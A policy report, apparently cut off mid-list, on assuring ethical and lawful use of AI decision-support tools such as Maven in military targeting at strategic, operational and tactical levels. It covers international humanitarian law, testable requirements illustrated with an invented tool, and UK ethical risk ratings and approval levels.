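# Assuring Ethical and Responsible Military Decisions Made with AI Support at Every Level of Command

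## What AI decision support in military command is, and what assuring it means

An AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to analyse information or recommend actions for a person who makes the decision. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, propose targets, compare plans and route supplies. The human decision separates them from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Assurance means finding out how much confidence is justified in such a system and in the decisions people make with it.

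The inputs are whatever a headquarters can collect. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation that states have mandated to protect people in armed conflict. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, lists satellite imagery, sensor data, social media feeds and mobile phone signals. What the software does with them varies. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), name six functions:

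- ingesting data into one knowledge base
- generating information that suits each user's role
- letting users build their own displays and reports
- automating steps that carry out a decision
- sharing the knowledge base with other users
- exchanging data directly with existing military systems

Only the second of these is advice in the ordinary sense, and automation begins after the decision.

The outputs differ too, as do the ways they fail. Computer vision labels objects in images. Other models estimate quantities, such as the civilian casualties an attack might cause, or rank targets and plans. Large language models summarise reports, answer questions and draft documents. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about what people will do, which lack good models and direct observations. The same screen may show a forecast of where a shell will land and a forecast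 of what an enemy commander intends, but the second deserves less trust.

### One system at three levels of command

Military organisations divide command into a strategic level (national leaders and top headquarters), an operational level (headquarters running a campaign) and a tactical level (units in combat). Each level has a documented use of either the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds, or the wider Pentagon programme behind it.

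At the strategic level, NATO runs its own version of the Maven Smart System at its top military headquarters, SHAPE, in Belgium. DefenseScoop reported that the stated purposes of the 2025 contract include intelligence fusion, targeting and planning. According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), the system reached that milestone on 22 June 2026 and is cleared for real missions as well as exercises. How much it changes strategic decisions is unclear. In March 2026, a NATO vice admiral told Janes (2026) that the alliance was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

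*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a much larger, operational example in which US forces used Maven during Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. The software combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the friendly unit best placed to strike each target, and generated courses of action. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, about 340 a day.

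In a tactical-level example from 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to describe the AI's role. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm.

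### What Maven is, and the claim about 20 people

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main industry partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes Maven, a programme with several lines of work including target-recognition models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform on which users see the results and act on them. The platform's language-model functions have run on Anthropic's Claude, though the Pentagon moved to replace Anthropic in 2026 after a contract dispute.

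The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Poland signed a contract for the system in November, according to Adamowski (2026), *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

Much of Maven's reputation rests on one comparison. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that run from simulations to live fire against practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development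 exercise. This is decent evidence that Maven removes a great deal of clerical labour, but the results may not carry over from exercises to war, and headcount does not measure how many of the proposed targets were the right ones.

Army leaders want to raise the rate to 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 people split these decisions evenly, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

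### The path of one decision

*AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an invented but realistic targeting case. That case and public accounts of Maven show where AI is used in targeting.

1. Data arrive: intercepted calls, satellite images of concealed vehicles, social media posts from nearby civilians. US Central Command's Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024. AI enters here first, labelling objects and linking reports. On a Maven screen a possible target appears inside a yellow box.
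2. AI ranks the candidates, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst checks the labels and picks one. This is target nomination, a proposal that comes before any decision to attack.
3. The analyst asks for strike options. AI pairs aircraft or other platforms with munitions, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
4. New intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only forces already on station. AI returns one with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate of civilian harm.
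5. People review. A targeting officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. AI decides nothing at this step, but it produced the estimates they are weighing.
6. The commander gives the order. For artillery, Maven then transfers the target data and fire order to the firing unit automatically.
7. The weapon takes effect and surveillance feeds show the result. AI enters again: according to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

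Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". They are right, although human staffs do this too, since commanders have always chosen among the options their staffs showed them. But a commander can ask a staff officer why an option is missing, which is harder to do with an AI system. A flaw in one model also repeats across every list it produces, whereas 2,000 people doing the same work would have made different mistakes.

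### The law the commander must satisfy

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules bear directly on step 5.

- Distinction, in the words of the ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), requires the parties to "distinguish at all times" between civilians and civilian objects on one side and combatants and military objectives on the other, and they may attack only the latter.
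- Proportionality, which Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, set out as customary law, prohibits an attack whose expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack, which Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* traces to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, oblige those who plan and carry out operations to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible steps to avoid or minimise harm to them.

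Software can estimate casualties, but deciding what is "excessive" or "feasible" requires judgement. The ICRC holds that a human must make that judgement, because the people who use the system must comply with the law and remain accountable for the result.

### The case for these systems and the case for concern

The first argument commanders make for AI decision support is speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools sift data in seconds and let leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, claims that decision support can improve the rigour of planning as well as its tempo.

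The US cycle for planning a day of air missions takes 72 hours, so a target is usually attacked three or four days after the guidance that calls for it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that AI could shorten one stage, matching aircraft to missions, from 12–18 hours to a few hours, most of them spent on human review. They are describing a proposal, and no such system yet runs the whole cycle.

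One argument for AI support is that people cannot look at everything they collect. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, sees the benefit in combining sources. AFCEA, an association for military communications professionals, reported his view that AI applied to only one system gives an incomplete picture.

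AI decision support might also reduce civilian harm. The ICRC itself suggests that AI could help commanders choose weapons that endanger fewer people, track where civilians are, and recognise protective emblems. Palantir now stresses this benefit too, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The record so far gives the claim little support. Shabibi examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that Maven had reduced it. However, the number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so the increase cannot be attributed to Maven either.

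Critics see risks in that speed. Nilza Amaral of the London institute Chatham House fears that approval of targets will become "a mere formality", because people under time pressure tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias). The ICRC adds that errors can cascade when several systems feed one decision, and that faster operations raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on computed estimates may displace the qualitative judgement that proportionality requires. The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, increased these concerns, although it remains unclear whether AI played any role.

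Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on AI as the basis for targeting decisions. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by the British advocacy group Article 36, asks states to halt AI-based target recommendations until international rules exist. Both demands rest on the absence of rules that would keep judgement and accountability with humans. They don't depend on proof that AI makes more mistakes than people do, and figures on targeting speed don't resolve that concern.

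The two camps disagree less about civilian harm than they appear to. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who want wider adoption, think the net effect will depend largely on how well the tools are implemented and overseen by people. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) likewise finds that protection of civilian infrastructure depends less on technological performance than on how people embed the tools in their decisions. If that is right, deciding whether a given headquarters should use a given tool requires evidence about that particular use, not just a general verdict on military AI.

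### What assurance means when people make the decision

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) defines assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument, so that decision makers understand how much confidence to place in a system. It warns that without assurance, forces may field a system while it is still unsafe or hold back a useful one too long.

Much of the evidence comes from verification, which checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks that it meets the user's real need. A University of York glossary therefore describes validation as evaluating whether the specification itself is correct. Suppose a specification calls for software that finds vehicles in drone video. A detector that finds nearly all of them passes verification. But if the commander needs to know which vehicles are military, the detector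 fails validation, and detecting vehicles more accurately won't help.

Any such result holds only within an operational design domain, the conditions for which developers designed and tested the system. An image classifier trained on pictures from European winters may miss tanks in a desert. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne saw a milder case when changing weather degraded an algorithm's performance, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Keeping a system within its domain is hard in war because an enemy has reason to behave in ways that the training data do not cover. The ICRC therefore recommends that forces use these systems only for tasks and in contexts for which they have specifically tested them.

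Even if all of this is done well for the software, the decision may still be unassured. In a hypothetical case, a system proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong. Reviewers at one headquarters catch 80 percent of the errors and let 10 through, while reviewers at another catch 20 percent and let 40 through. Both headquarters use the same software, so its test report would be the same. The difference comes from the reviewers' training, their workload, the time they are allowed and whether a junior officer feels free to object.

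Reviewers never see some errors, such as a lawful target missing from the list or a safer option that the software failed to generate. To catch these, people need enough knowledge and time to look beyond what the software shows them. CSET therefore tells commanders to judge the human-machine team "as a single system within a given context". The UK ministry takes the same position with the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", meaning human control suited to the system and its use, at any stage from design to operation. The evidence has to cover both how often an output is right and what the staff do with it.

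## Listing the decisions at each command level and writing requirements that can be tested

To test whether a headquarters uses AI responsibly, testers need a written definition of "responsibly" for the particular tool and job. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that testers who skip this step collect data that satisfy a process but don't inform anyone's judgement. Armed forces usually start from a short list of ethical principles. These lists are sensible and largely agree, but the principles don't specify what counts as passing a test.

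### What the lists of principles share and where they conflict

The US Department of Defense adopted five principles in 2020, NATO agreed six in 2021, and the UK Ministry of Defence published five in 2022. The ministry's directive, JSP 936, repeats the UK principles word for word. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, summarises the US principles.

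| Concern | US (2020) | NATO (2021) | UK (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answer for the result | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| People can understand the system | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| The system works, and resists attack | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| The system does not treat groups unfairly | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
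| People can control it or switch it off | Governable | Governability | Part of responsibility |
| Its use is lawful | No separate principle | Lawfulness | Separate part of the same policy |
| Effects on everyone it touches | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-centricity |

The British list adds human-centricity, which requires teams to assess the effects on every group of people involved. JSP 936 includes the targets of military action among those groups. The American list has a separate principle for switching off a system that does not behave as intended. A commander can always close the screen of a decision-support tool, but working without it is harder once a corps has disbanded the cell that used to do the work by hand.

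The lists conflict with one another less than the principles within any one list do. The first such conflict is between reliability and understanding. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB compare two ways of building an assistant that takes the rules of engagement into account. Engineers can inspect a hand-built model of the rules, but it is laborious to write and works poorly in new situations. A large language model can handle more situations, but nobody can fully interpret it. JSP 936 accepts that an individual output may be impossible to explain and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. That may satisfy the official who buys the system, but it is less help to a commander with one target on the screen, because a good average doesn't show whether the system is wrong about this target.

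The principles can also conflict in more ordinary ways. Explaining a system to its users may expose secrets or a supplier's intellectual property. Developers may over-represent rare objects such as ambulances in the training data to help the model recognise them, but the model may then detect ambulances that aren't there. JSP 936 does not rank the principles. Under it, teams should balance them case by case, and a senior officer in each organisation is responsible for ensuring that someone identifies and manages any trade-off with military effectiveness. Two competent teams could therefore strike different balances and both comply. Written requirements at least let other people challenge the balance, because each side of it has to be stated as a number.

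### Why a requirement must name the system and the use

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues against assessing or regulating military "AI" as a single category, because a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. It compares two products that both process intelligence. Clearview AI's software recognises faces, so the obvious worry is that it makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups. Primer's software transcribes and summarises intercepted speech, so a person's appearance is irrelevant, but the software might mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Each product would need a different test for bias, which the requirement "The system shall be free of bias" does not specify.

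Wood and colleagues also compare processing intelligence with nominating targets. The same error can occur in both, but a tool that nominates targets may let people offload the decision about who lives or dies, whereas intelligence software need not displace human judgement in that decision. They concede that context usually matters more than the system itself, and they set it aside only to save space. A requirement should therefore specify how the product will be used as well as naming the product.

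Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, show how much a tool's use can vary. An underwater vehicle may have to identify a mine in real time from noisy sensor data, so transparency means showing confidence levels quickly and failing safely. Satellite operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision, so they can audit the calculation in detail. Meerveld and Lindelauf combine five domains, five types of operation and three phases of conflict into 75 contexts. Applying NATO's six principles to each context gives 450 interpretations. No ministry will write that many, but a single tool needs only the few that match its actual jobs.

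### A fictional tool at three levels

Greywell is an invented system and the worked example from here on. It does three jobs for one country's forces.

- **Tactical:** for a brigade, it detects objects in drone and satellite imagery and ranks them by how urgently an analyst should look at them.
- **Operational:** for a corps, which commands the brigade and many other units, it ranks 200 target nominations a day.
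- **Strategic:** for a joint headquarters, which directs land, sea and air forces and advises ministers, it compares courses of action that the staff have drafted. It estimates how long each would take, what supplies it would need, and how many soldiers and civilians it might kill.

All three jobs depend on the same object detector. An object that the brigade confirms can become a nomination at the corps, and the joint headquarters uses figures from the corps's picture of enemy forces in its comparison.

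### From decisions to requirements in five steps

The steps below draw mainly on JSP 936, which scatters them across several chapters.

1. **List each decision the AI influences.** The decision to attack is the obvious entry, but a ranking also influences what nobody looks at. If analysts have time for the first 100 objects, Greywell has in effect decided to ignore the rest. JSP 936 recommends identifying what other sources the person has, because that shows how much influence the AI's advice carries. A brigade analyst with a separate drone feed can contradict Greywell. A joint planner whose only casualty estimate comes from Greywell can't.

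2. **Name who makes it.** For every agreed use, JSP 936 requires a statement of where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable. "The staff" is too vague, so the entry should give a post. Assaad and Hepworth (2025), in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, would settle the commander's role at the planning stage, along with what the system can and cannot do. In their example, a command system for a tactical unit takes no further action on a threat unless the commander decides. Testers can check that easily by leaving a recommendation unanswered.

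3. **State what may go wrong, and for whom.** JSP 936 requires an analysis of hazards, including failures in the data. It helps to write each one as an event that happens to somebody. Greywell labels a tractor towing irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher, and the corps kills the farmer. Greywell ranks a real launcher 190th, no one reviews it in time, and it fires on friendly troops. At the joint headquarters, old supply data make the slowest plan look impossible, and ministers never see the option that would have killed the fewest civilians.

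4. **Fix the conditions of use.** The limits may concern place, time or function. The brigade might use Greywell only over temperate farmland and towns, with imagery from sensors that the developers tested. The corps might use it for planned attacks but not for urgent requests from troops under fire. The joint headquarters might let it compare plans but not write them. Teams must also define how the tool responds to foreseeable inputs outside its design, such as the first heavy snow.

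5. **Turn each principle into a requirement with a measure and a limit.** Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, define a requirement as a statement that is unambiguous, testable or measurable, and necessary for the product to be acceptable. Both work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

For the last step, Boardman and McNeish describe a NATO research group's attempt to make human control testable. The group started from six things a person needs: freedom to choose among the options, the ability to change what the system does, time, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict its behaviour. It then drafted requirements for each, and one is that the system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for trained people to understand the situation, make a decision and act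 on it. The square brackets mark a value that each project must work out.

Suppose the corps fills in one bracket by deciding that a reviewer needs 20 minutes to check a nomination properly. Ten reviewers working seven hours a day on the task have 4,200 minutes between them, or 21 minutes for each of the 200 nominations, which is just enough to meet the requirement. If the corps also wants two people to check each nomination independently, the same ten reviewers can handle only 105 a day. The corps must then find more reviewers, shorten the list or admit that it has abandoned the requirement.

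Limits can also be based on current practice. Where AI supplements or replaces an existing method, JSP 936 requires teams to consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the team may aim to show that the new method is "Globally At Least Equivalent". This requires measuring how well the existing staff perform, which headquarters may never have done. A tool that makes fewer mistakes than analysts when identifying tanks but more when identifying ambulances could still be equivalent overall, so errors that kill civilians need a separate limit.

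The table gives part of the result for Greywell, using the British principles. All the limits are invented.

| Level and decision | Who decides | Requirement | Measure and limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical: which object to examine next | Brigade intelligence officer | Reliability: Greywell rarely labels a civilian vehicle as military | Share of civilian vehicles it mislabels in an independent test: at most 2% |
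| Tactical: whether to rely on the ranking today | Brigade intelligence officer | Reliability: Greywell warns when imagery falls outside the tested conditions | Share of such images that trigger a warning: at least 95% |
| Operational: which nominations go forward | Corps chief of targeting | Responsibility: reviewers have time to reject a nomination | Review time in the logs: at least 20 minutes for 95% of nominations |
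| Operational: which nominations go forward | Corps chief of targeting | Understanding: reviewers recognise a wrong nomination | Share of deliberately planted errors that they catch: at least 90% |
| Operational: whether to attack | Corps commander | Human-centricity: the commander knows which civilians are near the target | Age of the latest observation of civilians at the time of decision: at most 6 hours |
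| Strategic: which course of action to recommend to ministers | Joint commander | Understanding: planners know what the comparison depends on | Share of planners in an exercise who can name the assumption that would reverse the ranking: at least 90% |
| Strategic: which courses of action to discard | Joint head of plans | Bias and harm mitigation: no plan drops out only because data on it are thin | Share of discarded plans that a planner has re-examined without Greywell: 100% |

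Only the first two rows concern the software alone. The others mostly test what people know and do, and a supplier could not meet them by improving the model.

Whether the 2 percent limit is acceptable depends on how the output is used. If the brigade's sensors detect 5,000 civilian vehicles in a day, Greywell can label 100 of them as military and still pass. That is tolerable while each false label takes an analyst only a few moments to deal with, but it would be dangerous if the corps imported the labels directly as nominations. A full requirement would therefore state where the output may go next and how confident the testers must be that the true rate is within the limit. JSP 936 ties that confidence to the risk. The approval that Greywell needs depends on a separate rating of its ethical risk.

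### How far institutions have filled in the numbers

Published policy contains many more principles than limits. JSP 936 requires teams to set performance targets for AI components and acceptance criteria for human factors. For bias and effects on people, it requires analysis and mitigation but sets no level that a system must reach. Its cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point", because many supporting tools are still in development.

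The directive's second part has more detailed guidance but is not public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page from a training tool made with Dstl. Another page, *The UK's AI Principles*, describes a five-question starting exercise and a growing library of earlier projects, with the ethical concerns each raised and the remedies its team chose. In 2026 the UK's Defence AI Centre added a practitioner's handbook with templates for documenting models and whole systems. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, noted that the handbook's section on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises a 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, who found eight areas of difficulty in applying JSP 936, including managing evidence and human-AI interaction.

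American programmes have a similar gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a scenario involving targeting AI. Relevant controls often existed in principle, but the guidance that programmes follow did not consistently include them. Officials who do not already know what to ask for are therefore likely to rely on local expertise or the contractor's own approach. Letting the contractor set the limits is a poor option, because it has an interest in choosing a test its product will pass.

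### Why learned behaviour breaks the trail from requirement to code

Engineers of conventional software can trace a requirement to the code that satisfies it, and trace the code back to the requirement. In the chain that JSP 936 sets out, a requirement for the whole system leads to high-level software requirements, which state what the software must do. Those lead to low-level requirements, which state how the software will do it, and then to code and tests.

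Suppose the corps wants a warning on any nomination within 500 metres of a hospital. The low-level requirement is to calculate the distance to each hospital in a database and compare it with 500 metres. An inspector can read the lines of code that do this and test the software at 499 and 501 metres.

To meet a requirement to tell an ambulance from a military truck, developers give a model thousands of labelled pictures, and training adjusts its numerical weights until its answers mostly match the labels. No line of code contains a rule for telling the two apart, and reading the weights won't reveal one. According to JSP 936, the difficulty arises at the low-level requirements, where the team can still state what the software must do but can no longer write down how.

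Instead, the directive requires teams to demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The data specification therefore does part of what a code specification used to do. For ambulances, it might require pictures from the sensors the brigade uses, taken in every season and showing the vehicles of each medical service in the area. Developers must keep separate data for training, for their own tests and for verification by a separate team.

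This evidence is weaker than a readable rule. Correct answers on test pictures do not show what the model relied on, and JSP 936 warns that AI can respond to different features of the data than people do. Retraining can also change answers that were right, so the team has to repeat its tests when it updates the model. If the risk is major or higher, the directive calls for a recorded argument that AI is better than the alternatives. A sensible designer also keeps critical rules outside the learned part where possible. For example, Greywell's hospital warning can remain ordinary code even if a neural network found the target.

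### What the visual reconnaissance study builds, and what it leaves unmeasured

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB use three imagined use cases to try to move from principles to design. They chose five principles of their own: traceability, proportionality, governability, responsibility and reliability.

In the first case, a submarine officer scans the surface through a periscope camera. Software detects three vessels, labels two as civilian and cannot classify the third. It displays a warning with its confidence in each label and the harm a wrong choice could cause to the submarine or to civilians. The officer has to click to continue, and the software logs the click. Heatmaps then show which parts of the picture favoured each label. The "military" evidence is concentrated at the bow, where the officer zooms in and recognises a whaling harpoon. The submarine dives to avoid a collision.

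The white paper supports this story with a demonstration on one chosen photograph. A classifier trained on the 20 most common classes in a database of naval ships scored a whaling boat at 28 percent for "training ship", a fairly civilian class, and 20 percent for "patrol boat". The heatmaps came from a method that hides random parts of the image and records how the scores change. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB attribute the confusion to training data that probably contained no whaling boats. A requirement to cover the civilian vessels found in the patrol area might have exposed that gap before the submarine sailed.

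In the second case, an airborne sensor detects a group of people on one side of a military camp and a fast-moving vehicle on the other, and the system requests a closer look. Cameras show that the people are children playing and that the vehicle is a truck carrying armed men. The software recommends having local police escort the children away and taking stronger measures against the truck. Again, the officer must acknowledge each update and may act sooner or wait.

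In the third case, the software does more. An assistant in a chat window tells the operator whether an armoured vehicle is a valid target under the rules of engagement. It rules out a vehicle beside a school and later finds wounded soldiers there. A second assistant reports that a hostile convoy has become a valid target, and the operator verifies the report and approves the target.

Together, the cases translate traceability into logs, mandatory clicks and explanations, governability into a way to override or postpone, and reliability into warnings of low confidence. A buyer could specify these features, which are more concrete than most statements of principle. But the white paper reports no user trials or error rates for the systems it describes, and it sets no threshold for when a warning should appear. It calls for "high detection probabilities" and "adequate false alarm rates" but gives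 no figure for either.

A logged click doesn't show that the officer understood the warning, and people who must acknowledge dozens of messages a day may stop reading them. The corps would learn more by planting known errors among Greywell's nominations and counting how many the reviewers reject. The submarine case is an easy test of the warning because the classifier's scores were close. If the classifier had given the whaling boat 90 percent for "patrol boat", a warning that depends on close scores would not have appeared. In the chat case, the operator receives something close to a legal conclusion, so the test would have to include cases where the assistant applies the wrong rule without stating any uncertainty.

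### Can anyone write a requirement for proportionality?

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB make their strongest claim about proportionality. In the submarine case, they write that asking the user to distinguish a civilian from a military vessel "guarantees the proportionality". It does not, because identifying a vessel is a question of distinction, and proportionality arises only afterwards.

Proportionality is the hardest case for this method because commanders have no common unit for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. A corps limit of five expected civilian deaths per attack would permit five deaths for a trivial target but forbid an attack expected to kill six, even if it would save a town. Reviewers might also come to treat five deaths as an allowance. Requirements about dignity, or about how much risk soldiers should accept to spare civilians, raise similar doubts. Assaad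 and Hepworth leave ethics out of their method as "too broad and subjective to define and capture", and consider only whether people can trace actions and answer for them.

The objection is right that no score should replace the commander's judgement, but many of the conditions in which someone judges can be measured. Boardman and McNeish warn of "nominal human control", in which people are present to satisfy a policy but lack the time, understanding or power to affect the result. Testers can draw questions from their six dimensions. Did the corps commander have a current estimate of the civilians nearby, and know how uncertain it was? Was another weapon or a later hour available? Did a lawyer see the same file? Has this commander ever refused a nomination, and what happened then? The corps can require a written reason for each decision and have a second panel judge a sample of the same files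 without seeing the original answers. A majority vote would not make an attack proportionate, but frequent disagreement would be a reason to review the files, the training or the guidance.

People can game process checks, and someone still has to decide that 20 minutes is "sufficient". That decision is partly ethical, so a commander with authority over the operation should make it openly, not a software team. The checks are also better at exposing bad decisions than at certifying good ones. A commander with ample time, fresh information and a real alternative may still order an excessive attack. But if the logs record that a commander approved 40 attacks in ten minutes, reviewers can conclude that the commander did not weigh whether the attacks were proportionate, even though they have no unit for measuring proportionality.

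## Rating the ethical risk and finding who must approve

A project can meet every requirement and still leave some chance that Greywell contributes to a farmer's death. Someone must accept that risk, and in the UK its size determines how senior that person must be. *RoboTed* (2020), a case study in ethical risk assessment, takes its definitions from the British robotics standard BS 8611. Ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". Ethical risk is the probability of such harm, given how often people are exposed to the hazard and how severe it is. The standard adds these harms to the physical ones that safety engineers already rate. JSP 936 also counts psychological harm and discrimination alongside physical harm.

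### The rating and the approver in JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence requires an ethical risk rating for each use of an AI system, and a fresh assessment whenever a material change to the project's scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. The assessor considers the impact of a harm and its likelihood together. The rating must reflect the residual risk, which its directive defines as the severity that remains if the planned safeguards are in place and working as intended. Teams may not use the inherent risk (before any safeguards) or the target risk (the level the organisation hopes to reach). The residual rating determines who must approve.

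| Rating | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Minor | The organisation responsible, such as the Army, which may delegate to its ordinary business processes |
| Moderate | As for Minor |
| Major | A body with oversight across Defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
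| Critical | As for Severe |

The Severe and Critical ratings appear to share an approver, though the published layout is slightly unclear. *The UK's AI Principles* lists only four ratings and omits Severe.

Projects usually reach senior committees because they cost a lot or affect important outputs. Under this table, ethical risk alone can send them there, so a cheap piece of software may need a minister's approval. This rule is sensible for decision support, where software bought under a small contract can influence thousands of attacks.

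Ministry policy also gives "special attention" to AI in kinetic effects (the use of physical force) and to AI in novel and contentious applications. Teams must refer a project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, if its ethical risk warrants ownership at the top of the department. Special attention does not set a rating, so a targeting tool with strong safeguards could in principle stay at Moderate. The wording also leaves room to argue that a tool that only nominates targets does not count as AI in kinetic effects, because a person orders the attack. Counting such tools is safer, because a wrong nomination can get the wrong person killed even when a human gives the order.

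### Whether later guidance has changed the procedure

The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. It appears not to have published any version after V1.1 of November 2024. NOVA's *Statement of AI Ethics Assurance* (2026), which a small supplier of military training software issued in March, still cites V1.1. So does an article on command responsibility, written after September 2025, from The Cove, an Australian Army website.

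According to *Supporting Resources*, the unpublished Part 2 of the directive is an ethical risk toolkit. Judging by the training page, it leaves the approval levels in place. Teams calculate the rating under JSP 892, the ministry's general policy on risk management, and more guidance will follow. The page also says that urgent requirements may need an amended approach to handling and owning risk. It doesn't describe that approach, though it does say that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage". In a war, many requests for new software will be urgent, so this exception could matter more than the table.

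In October 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence reported that its organisations manage AI risks at the lowest appropriate level and that local methods vary. Novel, higher-risk or contentious uses may still need sign-off from very senior officials or ministers. The ministry didn't say how many uses received each rating, so outsiders can't tell how often these officials or ministers are asked to approve one.

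### The UK toolkit applied to a tool that advises commanders

The toolkit starts with a library of earlier projects and a primer of five questions:

- What are you trying to achieve, and which human decisions will the AI replace, support or inform?
- Why use AI and not another approach?
- Who might be affected, and how?
- Where will people use it, and under what time pressure?
- How might it fail or be misused, and what would follow?

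The last question also covers the downsides of not using the tool. Teams then identify everyone with a stake in the system and work through a one-page question sheet for each of the five British principles.

A published training case, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, applies these steps to a system that uses battlefield data to recommend strategic and tactical decisions. The expected benefits are faster decisions, fewer staff officers and a smaller forward headquarters. The team saw from the library and the primer that many of the decisions would be matters of life and death for soldiers on both sides and for civilians, and then wrote best-case and worst-case scenarios. In the worst case, a commander under time pressure orders a strike on the system's advice. The data on civilian movements are flawed, and the strike kills an excessive number of people and fails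 to achieve its military objective.

Most of the proposed remedies change the system's design. The system should show its uncertainty, explain its recommendation, offer alternative courses of action and require human approval whenever the risk to civilians is high. It might also require an extra check of the data before it recommends an airstrike. Independent assessors would then help with monitoring and audits.

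These remedies are reasonable, but the case gives no impact, likelihood or residual rating and names no approver. It therefore shows a reader how to find a risk, but not how to decide whether the Army or a minister should accept it. It also treats the removal of staff officers purely as a benefit, although those officers might have noticed that the civilian data were wrong.

### The Australian method

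Australia began earlier and took a different route. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, reported on a 2019 workshop in Canberra that brought together 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants proposed 84 hypotheses about ethical AI on an online platform, attached evidence for or against them, and voted. The organisers kept those with enough support, consulted defence officials, and arranged the results into 20 topics under five "facets":

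- **Responsibility** asks who answers for the AI, and covers the education of personnel and the role of command.
- **Governance** is about keeping the AI under control. Its seven topics include human factors, resilience and whether the system reports how confident it is in its advice.
- **Trust** also has seven topics, among them safety, testing, possible misuse and the supply chain.
- **Law** deals with protected symbols, enemies who surrender, and de-escalation.
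- **Traceability** concerns the records that let people explain what the AI did and account for it.

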